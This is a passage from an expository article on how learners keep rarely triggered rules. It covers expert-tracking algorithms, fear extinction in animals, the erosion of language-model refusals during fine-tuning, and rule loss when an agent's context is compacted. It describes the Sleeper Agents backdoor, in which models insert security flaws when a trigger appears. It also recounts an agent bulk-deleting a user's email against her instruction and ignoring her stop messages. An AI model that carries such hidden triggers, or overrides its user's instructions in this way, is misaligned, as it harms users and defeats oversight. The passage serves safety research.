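The simplest mixture is a plain average. If "keep out" led in a tenth of all past rounds, its floor becomes about 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, and it returns after seven rounds of losses instead of ten. The advantage grows with the number of experts. With a million experts, fixed share would need 19 rounds, while mixing past posteriors would still need seven.

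But this helps a rule only in proportion to how often it has led. If "keep out" led in one past round in 2,000, its floor would be 1 in 200,000 and it would need 13 rounds, more than it would need under fixed share with 100 experts. A designer can prevent this by reserving part of α for the original equal weights, as Bousquet and Warmuth did in the version they tuned for their experiments.

The simulations used 20,000 artificial experts. In each section of 200 rounds, one expert had an average squared error of 0.0075 and the rest had 0.083. Ten experts took turns as the best, and the cycle ran three times. Fixed share recovered equally slowly at every switch. Mixing past posteriors did slightly worse than fixed share in the first cycle, when every good expert was new, but clearly better once earlier experts began to return. By then, each returning expert's weight had stayed raised for about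 2,000 rounds.

Another simulation is a better test for a rare value, because one expert was best for 200 rounds at a time and a second for only 50. Under fixed share, the second expert's weight never rose far enough for the learner to switch, and the learner did worse than one that made no allowance for change. With mixing past posteriors, each 50-round section left the weight a little higher than the last, and after five of these sections it could recover in time for the learner to switch. A constraint could follow the same pattern, but the robot would still fail in the meantime.

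The guarantees limit the learner's regret compared with the best sequence of experts in hindsight. Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, set out the bounds side by side. For T rounds, k switches and m distinct experts in the best sequence, they are:

fixed share: c[(k + 1) ln n + k ln((T − 1)/k) + k]

mixing past posteriors: c[m ln n + 2k ln((T − 1)/k) + k ln(m − 1) + k + k ln ln(eT)]

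The constant c depends on how the researchers measure loss, and the second bound is for a mixture that favours recent rounds. The factor ln n is the extra loss from finding one expert among n. The bound for fixed share includes this loss for every section, while the bound for mixing past posteriors includes it only once for each distinct expert but doubles the term for locating each switch.

The table shows the results of both formulas, in units of c, for two of Bousquet and Warmuth's simulations. The last row gives the bound for Freund's own solution, which takes too much computation to be practical.

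| Method | 10 recurring experts, 29 switches, 6,000 rounds | 9 recurring experts, 208 switches, 21,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 481 | 3,238 |
| Mixing past posteriors | 567 | 3,147 |
| Freund's solution | 339 | 1,705 |

With 29 switches, the guarantee for mixing past posteriors is weaker than the one for fixed share, although the method did better in the simulation once experts began to return. Robinson and Herbster proved a tighter bound for an algorithm with memory. Under mild assumptions about n, this bound is also tighter than the one for fixed share whenever m is no larger than k.

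*Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* (2019) extends long-term memory to bandit problems such as version B of the gate, but the robot would still have to enter to find out that the danger had returned.

### Sleeping experts

At the gate, a visible signal already marks the situation in which the rule applies. *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, by Freund, Schapire and colleagues, shows how to use such a signal. Its experts, called specialists, are awake in rounds where they make a prediction and asleep in rounds where they abstain. The algorithm updates only the weights of awake specialists, rescales them so that their total stays the same, and leaves the other weights unchanged. In text classification, for example, a specialist might be awake only when a particular word appears, so its weight stays the same no matter how many documents without that word come in between.

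If "keep out" and "go in" are awake only during alarms, a million quiet steps change neither weight. The guarantee for a single specialist i follows from the paper's main theorem for log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome:

learner's loss while i is awake ≤ specialist i's loss in the same rounds + ln(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the specialist's starting weight. With 10,000 specialists that start equal, the extra loss is at most 9.2 in total over all the alarms the robot ever meets, however far apart they are.

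The basic algorithm never discounts old evidence, so it clears stale values slowly. If 50 alarms have each added 1 in favour of "keep out" and the machine then stops for good, it takes 50 harmless alarms before the robot no longer favours "keep out". Applying fixed share among the awake specialists, with a floor of 1 in 10,000, would reduce this to about ten. Evidence would then lose weight with each alarm rather than with each step. This still wouldn't help at the blind corner, where the relevant specialist is awake at every crossing.

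A specialist that keeps learning can also lose what it has learned, even if its weight is preserved. In *Freezing and Sleeping*, Koolen and van Erven (2010) ask whether such experts should learn from all the data or only part of it. For the gate, learning only from alarms seems safer, because a network trained on every quiet passage could keep its full weight while its prediction of danger weakened.

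### When there is no list of rules

All these methods choose from a finite list, whereas the parameters of a neural network can vary continuously. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, show that memory may be much harder to use in the continuous case. They study decisions made up of d numbers and exp-concave losses, a class that includes squared errors over a limited range. If the best decision switches k times among m recurring ones, a learner with unlimited computing time can keep its regret to order md + k, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best known efficient method relearns after every switch, and its regret is of order dk.

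With d = 10,000, k = 1,000 and m = 2, these expressions come to 21,000 and 10 million. Assos and colleagues prove that even when only two decisions recur, no efficient algorithm can guarantee regret of a substantially lower order than k√d, which is 100,000 here. The proof assumes a standard kind of conjecture about how hard it is to detect a hidden cluster in random data. These figures leave out constants, so they indicate only growth rates.

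Relearning after each switch between situations is already easy when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. When relearning is harder, a designer who knows which situations recur can label them, which spares the learner a difficult search.

### What extinction leaves in place

Animals also seem to keep values that they have stopped applying. If a tone that used to predict a shock keeps sounding without one (extinction), a learner with a constant step size overwrites its old estimate. An animal's fear usually fades too, but it often returns. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* lists three triggers for this return: the passage of time (*spontaneous recovery*), a change of context (*renewal*) and a shock without the tone (*reinstatement*). *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent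 behavior* describes a common test of renewal, in which an animal learns the fear in one box, loses it in another and shows it again on returning to the first. For the fear to return, at least part of the old association must have survived.

*Latent-cause models*, which Gershman, Blei and Niv introduced in 2010, explain this by assuming that the animal groups its experiences by the hidden condition that produced them. It works out which cause is active with Bayes' rule:

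P(cause | evidence) ∝ P(cause) × P(evidence | cause)

According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, an animal infers a new cause when the existing ones predict badly. New evidence then changes the association stored under the new cause and leaves the old one intact. *Hippocampal remapping as hidden state inference* similarly states that animals form new memories in states they take to be unfamiliar and update old memories in states they recognise.

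The robot could do the same. Suppose its stored cause, "machine running", predicts harm on 99% of entries, while an unknown new cause predicts it on 50%. The robot starts out 99% sure that the machine is running. That probability falls to 66% after one harmless alarm in version A and to 4% after two. The robot then starts a new record for the new cause and keeps the −100 under the old one.

By the following winter, the robot expects harm on only 1% of entries under "machine idle". If it thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machine has restarted, a single harmful entry raises this to 9%, well above the 1% at which waiting becomes worthwhile. The robot can then recall the full −100 without relearning it. To avoid even that one harmful entry, it needs a sign that the machine is running, such as a power light. Context plays this role in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state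 learning*, where it changes the animal's belief about which state is active but not the strength of the stored association.

### Gradual and abrupt extinction

If a sudden change leads an animal to start a new record, a gradual one might lead it to alter the old record instead. Gershman, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013), using rats that had heard three tones, each ending in a shock. A day later, every rat heard 24 more tones. One group received no shocks. A gradual group received shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A reverse group received the same number, on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent. No group received shocks on the last nine tones.

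In the first experiment, with 15 or 16 rats per group, the researchers tested for spontaneous recovery 30 days later. In the second, with 8 to 12 per group, they gave the rats two shocks without a tone and tested for reinstatement the next day. The table shows the percentage of the tone's duration that rats spent frozen in fear.

| Group | Spontaneous recovery: end of extinction → test | Reinstatement: end of extinction → test |
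|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 24 → 28 | 13 → 54 |
| Gradual | 30 → 22 | 26 → 32 |
| Reverse | 27 → 34 | 23 → 56 |

Fear returned less in the gradual group in both experiments, and the comparison with the reverse group shows that the number of shocks wasn't the reason. The result fits the latent-cause account, but the groups were small. In the first experiment, the gradual group's final level was only 6 percentage points below that of the group without shocks.

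A January 2026 preprint by Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, challenges this account. The researchers taught mice that each of two tones was followed by sugar half the time, then stopped rewarding tone A. Mice that then heard only tone A relearned its meaning within a few trials when the rewards resumed, so they had kept the memory. For other mice, the researchers mixed in rewarded trials of tone B while tone A went unrewarded. These mice relearned tone A no faster than they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it.

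In the crucial test, mice had five daily sessions of tone A without rewards, then sessions of only tone B with rewards. They later relearned tone A slowly. Latent-cause models predict that the tone B sessions should not erase the memory of tone A, because the mice had already assigned the unrewarded trials to a new cause. Jeong and colleagues propose that an animal stores how often a reward was preceded by the tone, and updates this record only when a reward arrives. Rewards without the tone would therefore erase the memory.

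This doesn't obviously explain the rats, since every shock in the gradual group's extinction session came with a tone. And the mice were learning about sugar rather than danger. Still, events elsewhere appear to have damaged a memory already in storage, so a designer shouldn't assume setting a value aside will protect it.

### Memory with several timescales

A learner can also keep an old value without identifying the situation, by storing it at several speeds. In a model of synapses (the connections between brain cells) that Benna and Fusi published in 2016, each connection has a chain of linked variables. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018), which applies the model to learning agents, pictures the chain as a row of beakers joined by tubes. The beakers get larger along the row and the tubes get narrower. New learning changes the level in the first beaker, and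 liquid then flows slowly between neighbours until their levels match:

size of beaker × rate of change of its level = Σ (tube width × difference in level from each neighbour)

Suppose the gate penalty is stored in two beakers, of sizes 1 and 9, both at −100. A few harmless readings quickly raise the small one to 0, and the robot starts to enter. If the readings stop, liquid flows back until both settle at −90. The old value returns by itself, rather like spontaneous recovery, even if the gate is now safe. This is useful if the harmless readings were faulty but not if the technician has removed the machine.

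A long chain makes memories fade approximately by a power law instead of exponentially. The difference is large for old memories. With a decay rate of 0.001, an exponential memory falls to half its strength after about 690 steps and to a hundredth after 4,600. A memory that follows

strength = (1 + n/s)^(−1/2)

falls to half at the same time if s = 231, but takes 2.3 million steps to reach a hundredth. It also protects severe penalties much better. If the penalty at the gate were 1,000 instead of 100, exponential decay would reverse the robot's choice after 6,900 steps, and the power law only after about 230 million.

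Those figures apply the power law directly to an estimate, but Benna and Fusi derived it for the strength of a memory relative to the noise from later changes. They assumed that those changes were random and uncorrelated. Quiet passages through the gate break that assumption because they all push the estimate in a similar direction. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) notes more generally that real-world data violate some of the model's simplifying assumptions. A finite chain can also follow the power law only up to the timescale of its slowest variable.

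### When the robot misreads the situation

A value stored by situation is useful only if the robot recognises the situation. If the robot misses 5% of alarms, it will enter during those alarms even though its stored value of −100 is correct. Average accuracy would hardly reveal this, because a recogniser that never reports an alarm is right on 99.95% of steps.

The ability to recognize a situation is usually learned too, so it can fade in the same way as the value it is used to recall. A network that learns to detect alarms from camera images trains on 1,999 quiet steps for each alarm, and training on the quiet steps can make it worse at detecting alarms. Wiring the alarm signal directly into the choice of stored value avoids this problem, but only for situations the designer has anticipated.

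Animals can't always infer a new situation either. *The hippocampus as a generative model* reports no renewal after rapid extinction in young rats or in adult rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. This suggests that these rats fail to separate the two phases and so overwrite the old association.

A robot can also store a new danger under the wrong situation. Suppose gas leaks behind the gate in summer, and the robot attributes the harm to the machine. It will then recall the rule for "machine running" and wait. But when it sees that the power light is off, it will switch to the record for "machine idle", which still rates entering as safe, and the leak will harm it again.

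Dividing experience too finely causes a different problem. If the robot treats a new lamp colour as a new situation and starts its estimate at 0, it will go through a gate it already knew to be dangerous. If it kept ten separate records for the same gate, each would also receive only a tenth of the evidence, or about one alarm in 20,000 steps. Starting a new record with the most severe penalty from similar situations is safer, although the robot then incurs a penalty of 1 for each needless wait until evidence shows that entering is safe.

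Storing values by situation can also make harmful behaviour harder to find, because a language model may behave well in ordinary tests but act differently when a particular trigger appears.

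## Keeping safety training through further training of neural networks

A language model's refusals are also values that apply only in certain situations. Developers train the model to answer most requests but refuse harmful ones, such as requests for help making a weapon. They or their customers may later train it on a new skill, which is called *fine-tuning*. If the new data contain no harmful requests, the model gets no practice at refusing them, and its refusals can weaken even though no example shows it complying with a harmful request.

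The loss can be large. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to the language model Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school maths problems. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to 66% of harmful requests. The figure was 46% when they fine-tuned it on programming tasks instead, and only 6% when they trained it to label film reviews as positive or negative.

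### Why harmless training weakens refusals

A toy example shows how interference can cause this. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for refusing into a total and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−total)). Every request contributes −5 through shared weights, and harmful content adds 10 through separate weights. An ordinary request totals −5, so the network almost always answers it. A harmful request totals +5, so the network refuses it 99% of the time.

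A developer now trains the model on maths problems, and every example answers the question directly. This makes the shared contribution more negative. If it falls to −11, the model answers maths problems even more reliably. But a harmful request now totals −1, so the model refuses it only 27% of the time, even though the weights that detect harmful content haven't changed.

Real networks don't separate their weights this neatly, but some research points to a similar problem. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, cite earlier work attributing the fragility of safety training to its concentration in the first few words of an answer. A maths solution starts with the working, so training on each one probably makes the model less likely to start with a refusal. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that, in a simple classifier,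 fitting the style of new answers can shift the boundary between categories and disrupt what the model learned earlier, even when every new example is correct.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They tried all six orders, and every one made the models give harmful answers more often. On average, the rate rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral. The order mattered a lot, since science questions raised Llama's rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the orders that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average. Unlike with value decay, then, the number of updates alone doesn't determine how long a refusal lasts.

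Training often includes *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update and so resembles value decay with a baseline of 0. Weight decay is probably too weak to explain the loss of safety training. With the settings that Alssum and colleagues used for the maths problems, 3,000 updates to a full network would shrink an unused weight by at most 1.5%.

Fine-tuning can also remove needless caution. Llama initially refused 72% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After ordinary fine-tuning in three of the orders, it refused 11% of them, but its rate of harmful answers rose to 38%. A developer who measured only needless refusals would conclude that the model had improved.

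### Safety as the first task in a sequence

Alssum and colleagues treat safety as the first of two tasks. Safety training produces weights θ_safe with a low loss on safety examples, L_safe. Fine-tuning then looks for weights θ* with a low loss on the customer's data, L_user. The goal is to achieve this while keeping

L_safe(θ*) ≈ L_safe(θ_safe)

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only L_user, so it does nothing to stop L_safe from rising. Researchers who study *continual learning*, or training on a sequence of tasks, have developed several ways to prevent this.

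*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) anchors each weight to its old value, with more force for weights that seem important:

loss = L_user(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Here λ sets the overall strength of the anchor and Fᵢ is the estimated importance of weight i. The usual estimate is

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

over examples of the old task, where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y for input x. A weight is important if changing it slightly would noticeably change the model's answers to those examples.

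*Dark experience replay* (DER) stores some safety prompts together with the safe model's scores for each possible next word. During fine-tuning, it penalises the squared difference between the current scores and the stored ones. Training one model to match another's outputs or internal signals is called *distillation*. *Learning without forgetting* (LwF) also uses distillation but stores no safety prompts. It keeps the network's internal signals on the new data close to the safe model's.

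*A-GEM* instead constrains the gradient. Let g be the gradient for the new task and s the gradient for stored safety examples. If their overlap g·s is negative, the update would damage safety, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

g ← g − (g·s / ‖s‖²)s

For a small enough step, this prevents the average loss on those examples from rising. It doesn't protect each example separately, so better performance on common kinds of harm could mask worse performance on a rare one.

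The table shows results for Llama 2 7B when the new data were harmless. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, followed by the score on the new task. MagMax merges the weight changes from the two stages of training, and Refresh combines replay with a brief unlearning step.

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
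| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

A-GEM had the best balance on harmless data, with no measured loss of performance on film reviews or code. DER was close behind. Its maths score was 2.8 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, or 14 of the 500 test problems, a difference small enough to be chance. EWC did worst overall. With it, the model gave harmful answers to 45% of requests after the maths training, and the coding score fell by more than half.

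The ranking changed when Alssum and colleagues replaced 10% of the customer's data with harmful examples. After the maths training, the rate of harmful answers was 2.3% with DER but 16.6% with A-GEM, whose gradient projection works poorly when new data directly contradicts the safety training, as it did here. The published rates for LwF are identical with and without the 10% of harmful examples on all three tasks, which may be a copying error and needs checking. With 30% harmful examples, the rate was still only 4.8% with DER but rose to 59.9% with LwF.

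### Replaying examples or copying the old model

Replay can mean two different things. A developer can train the model again on approved answers to stored prompts or, as in DER, train it to reproduce its own earlier scores for them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated the two with the loss

L = task loss + β × loss on approved answers + α × squared difference from the original model's scores

and set α and β to 0 or 1. Every version with replay used the same 500 stored prompts alongside 5,000 examples of each new task. The stored set had 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. The table gives averages over three task orders.

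| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Needless refusals, XSTest | Needless refusals, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None (original model) | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| | Task only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| | Task and approved answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| | Task and original scores | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| | Task and both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None (original model) | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
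| | Task only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| | Task and approved answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| | Task and original scores | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| | Task and both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Copying the original scores kept each model close to its original behavior. This helped keep Llama's valid refusals but also preserved Mistral's high rate of harmful answers. It preserved Llama's needless refusals too, because distillation keeps stale and valid values alike. DER did better in the tests by Alssum and colleagues, probably because they copied scores from a model that had just had safety training.

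Training on approved answers reduced harmful answers to well below the original level, so it must have added new refusals as well as preserving old ones. But it also made Mistral refuse two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. A more balanced buffer, with 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, cut those refusals by 11 to 15 percentage points in two task orders but raised harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

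Performance on the three new tasks barely changed with the method, so it didn't show the lost safety or the excess caution. The network's internal signals weren't a reliable warning either. Earlier research found a direction in these signals that separates harmful from harmless prompts and seems to control refusal. In Mistral, copying the original scores kept this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976, yet the model still gave harmful answers to 46.7% of requests. Training on approved answers rotated the direction much further, to a similarity of 0.718, but reduced harmful answers to 1%.

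These results come from small models and a single source of replay prompts, and automated judges scored every answer. They don't show how the methods would perform over dozens of tasks or against attackers who adapt to them.

### How many safety examples are enough

Replay adds little training if a small number of examples is enough. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 50 to 1,000 safety examples. They chose the safety examples either at random or with a method that picked only refusals of harmful requests and spread them evenly over categories of harm. The table shows the percentage of adversarial prompts that produced unsafe answers. Pham and colleagues estimate that the figure would be 58% with no safety examples. The last column is calculated from their batch size of 128.

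| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals spread over categories | Training batches with no safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% | 73% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% | 53% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% | 20% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% | Under 1% |

Careful selection helped most when examples were scarce. It reduced unsafe answers by about 7 percentage points with 100 examples but by less than 1 point with 1,000. Most of the benefit came from the first 250 to 500 examples, and larger doses led to more needless refusals. (The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% more data. The matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5%.)

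A model with recent safety training may need less replay. Alssum and colleagues used 10,000 safety examples in the first stage. Replaying 50 of them with DER kept harmful answers to 3.5%, and replaying 250 kept them to 2.3%. In this test, 10% of the examples in the maths data were harmful, so the replay also had to counteract contradictory training.

The amount of replay for a rare constraint should depend on how quickly training erodes the behaviour, not on how often the situation occurs in use. Intrinsic fear, for example, draws half of its fear network's training examples from the danger buffer, even when danger is rare. Replay protects only what resembles the stored examples, so someone must first recognise the constraint and save suitable cases.

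### When the task changes but the constraint doesn't

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement-learning agents. One controls a simulated running robot that loses or regains a leg every million steps and must stay below a speed limit. Another controls a robotic arm that closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence, and must not tip over a coffee mug in its way.

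The rule about the mug stayed the same throughout, but violations spiked when the task changed, even with constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm for learning under safety constraints. Violations spiked again when the agent returned to the button task, which suggests it had lost some of what it had learned there.

Adding EWC to a standard algorithm improved safety only slightly. The running robot's average safety cost, which counts steps above the speed limit, fell from 7,368 to 6,423. Coursey and colleagues then also subtracted five times the safety cost from the reward, and they call this combination Safe EWC. The cost fell to 393, below the 496 for CPO, and the final reward was about a fifth lower than with the standard algorithm. Their ablation did not include an agent with only the penalty, so most of this improvement could have come from the penalty.

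Safe EWC avoided the spike in violations and cut the safety cost to about a third of CPO's, but the arm completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% under CPO. An arm that seldom reaches its target has fewer chances to hit the mug, so the low safety cost is weak evidence that it remembered the constraint.

The penalty also has to be in the reward. When Coursey and colleagues added it to the training loss instead, the published figures for the running robot exactly matched those for EWC without a penalty, probably because a recorded penalty doesn't depend on the network's current weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient.

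### Weights that matter only in rare situations

EWC can also fail because of the data used to estimate each weight's importance. Suppose one weight affects the gate robot's choice only during alarms, another affects its steering at every step, and their squared gradients are equally large when the weights are in use. Alarms occur at one step in 2,000, so if the designer averages over ordinary operation, the alarm weight's estimated importance is 2,000 times lower. Training can then move it about 45 times as far (the square root of 2,000) for the same penalty.

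A small sample makes this worse. Coursey and colleagues estimate importance from the final episode of each task, which lasts 500 steps in the tasks with the arm. At the gate, a sample of 500 steps would contain no alarm 78% of the time. The alarm weight would then have an importance of zero, and EWC wouldn't protect it. Their experiments don't isolate this problem, since the mug is on the table in every episode.

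Even a sample with enough alarms can give a strong constraint a low score. For a choice between two actions, the average squared gradient with respect to the difference in their logits is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. A robot that waits at 99.9% of alarms scores about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for an even choice. The low score is partly justified, because it takes a larger change to reverse a confident choice. But the changes from a long series of new tasks could still add up to enough to reverse it.

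Coursey and colleagues also tried changing the importance estimate itself, weighting each sample by 1/(c + 1), where c is its safety cost, to preserve behaviour that had been safe. A moment with the mug lying flat has a cost of 90, so it counted 1/91 as much as a moment with no cost. This weighting did not reliably reduce violations. It could be a poor choice for rare constraints in particular, because the relevant network weights may matter most in the high-cost moments.

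Estimating each weight's importance from examples of the constraint itself, such as staged alarms or harmful prompts with refusals, is better but may still not be enough. Alssum and colleagues tested an EWC formula that measures importance for the safety task, yet the model gave many harmful answers after the maths training. One likely reason is that the penalty treats each weight separately, so it does not account for damage from several weights changing together. Researchers could test the blind spot directly by training two copies of a network with EWC, estimating importance from ordinary data for one and from examples of the constraint for the other, and comparing how well each copy kept the constraint.

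Methods that reset parts of a network carry a similar risk. Networks can gradually lose their ability to learn during long training. Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues published in 2024, counters this by regularly reinitialising a few units that contribute little to the output. If the program measures contribution as a running average with a decay factor of 0.99, a unit that is active only during alarms will have less than 1% of its score left after 500 steps without an alarm, and could be among the first units the program resets. A reset removes the unit's learned function all at once, unlike interference.

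How much safety suffers when units with low contribution scores are reset depends on whether it relies on a few specialised units. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite one study that located safety in roughly 5% of a model's neurons and others that found it spread over several directions. If the units that support safety also contribute to ordinary tasks, their scores will stay high and they won't be reset. To protect specialised units, the designer could measure each unit's contribution separately on ordinary data and on each stored constraint, and reset a unit only if all its scores are low.

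### When the absence of a trigger protects a behaviour

Some learned behaviour survives further training in which its trigger never appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Later safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, often failed to remove the behaviour.

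This seems to conflict with the erosion of refusals, since harmful requests were also absent from the harmless fine-tuning data. The toy example suggests how both can happen. Training without the trigger produces no gradient for weights that respond only to the trigger, so the trigger's absence protects those weights. But the final choice also depends on shared weights, which keep changing. If a harmful request's total is +5, the model switches to complying when the shared contribution falls by 6. If a distinctive trigger adds 40 instead of 10, the same drop takes the total from 35 to 29, and the behaviour doesn't change.

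A behaviour that further training doesn't exercise is most likely to survive if it has a distinctive trigger and the network favours it over the alternatives by a large margin. Training is more likely to weaken it when the trigger looks like ordinary input or the new tasks teach the opposite response in similar situations. Refusals are especially exposed because most harmful requests have the same form as harmless ones but call for a different opening to the answer. A constraint tied to a dedicated alarm signal should be safer. This account is an inference from how gradients work, and real networks may not keep trigger-specific weights separate.

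A designer could protect a safety rule from further training by giving it its own clear input signal and training it to a large margin. That isn't possible for every rule, because people who make harmful requests won't label them as harmful. The same protection applies to stale values and planted flaws. If developers don't know the trigger, ordinary training is unlikely to include the examples that would remove the behaviour.

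### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

How much a model forgets also depends on how it learns the new task. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy answers from people or another model. In *on-policy* reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. According to *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), recent comparisons have found that reinforcement learning often preserves earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning for a similar gain on the new task.

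Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain this by how far training moves the model from its original answers. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) ln[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)], summed over answers y

where π₀ is the original model and π is the new one. Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time, B 20% and a wrong answer C 10%, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning might shift these to 77%, 22% and 1%, a divergence of 0.14. Supervised training on examples that all use B might produce 1%, 98% and 1%, a divergence of 2.9. Both new models are right 99% of the time, but the second has changed much more.

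Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a robot task. Across dozens of training settings, reinforcement learning gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than supervised training did. A curve based on KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models and 96% in a small image-classification problem. In that problem, supervised training on the correct answers closest to the original model's own caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers seems to matter more than the algorithm.

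This evidence may not apply to refusals. The benchmarks for earlier abilities tested knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming, but not responses to harmful requests. The new-task prompts used to measure KL divergence would not normally include harmful requests either. In the toy example, lowering the shared contribution from −5 to −11 reduces refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 27%, but the divergence on ordinary requests is only 0.03.

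Later studies also found exceptions to the KL explanation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning retained more than a supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), which measured drift differently, found two models that had drifted almost equally but kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance. Supervised training does not always do worse, either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a supervised model beat the reinforcement-learning models on a difficult science test. The paper links forgetting to how well the teacher's examples suit the student.

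Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the reported forgetting results from poor training settings. In one test on tool use, supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier performance. In another, on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. An on-policy method designed to prevent forgetting also caused a lot of it at some settings where the model learned the new task well. Shenfeld and colleagues did compare many settings, so poor tuning may not explain all of the gap they found. But a developer who sees safety fading should try a lower learning rate before switching to another kind of training.

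Joshi and colleagues include jailbreak resistance and refusal of harmful prompts among nine categories of earlier ability. Their main rule for choosing settings adds the gain on the new task to the change in the average over all nine. A 45-point fall in refusals alone would lower that average by 5 points, which a 5-point gain on the new task would cancel out. They also describe a rule that maximises the gain while limiting the average loss. A developer could adapt this rule by setting a separate limit for each safety category, so that improvements elsewhere can't make up for lost refusals.

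## Keeping a rule when an agent's context is compacted

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but many of a deployed model's rules exist only as text. An *agent* here is a language model that works through a long task by calling tools such as an email client or a database. Its user or operator states rules in plain language, such as "ask me before you delete anything". These rules are part of the model's *context*, the text it receives at each step. When the context is about to exceed its maximum length, the program that runs the agent (the *harness*) shortens the older part. This is called *compaction*, and in most harnesses a model writes a summary that replaces the original text.

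Compaction can erase a stated instruction, but it doesn't erase learned values because the model's weights stay the same. The model can follow the instruction again as soon as someone repeats it.

In the simplest form of compaction, the harness keeps only the latest messages, so a rule lasts until enough new text pushes it out, like the record of an alarm in a fixed window. A summary could carry a rule forward indefinitely, but it has to be short, and its purpose is to let the agent continue its task. Suppose a language model directs the warehouse robots, and on Monday morning a supervisor tells it to keep them out of the gate during alarms. Thousands of messages about aisles follow that day, and none about alarms. A summary written that evening will probably list the unfinished deliveries and leave out the gate. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*,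 suggest that rules disappear first because the agent can continue its task without them, even though it needs them to do the task correctly.

### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, used an open-source assistant called OpenClaw to sort her email. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process. It began deleting emails in bulk. She sent four messages in three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued until she ran to the computer and shut the program down.

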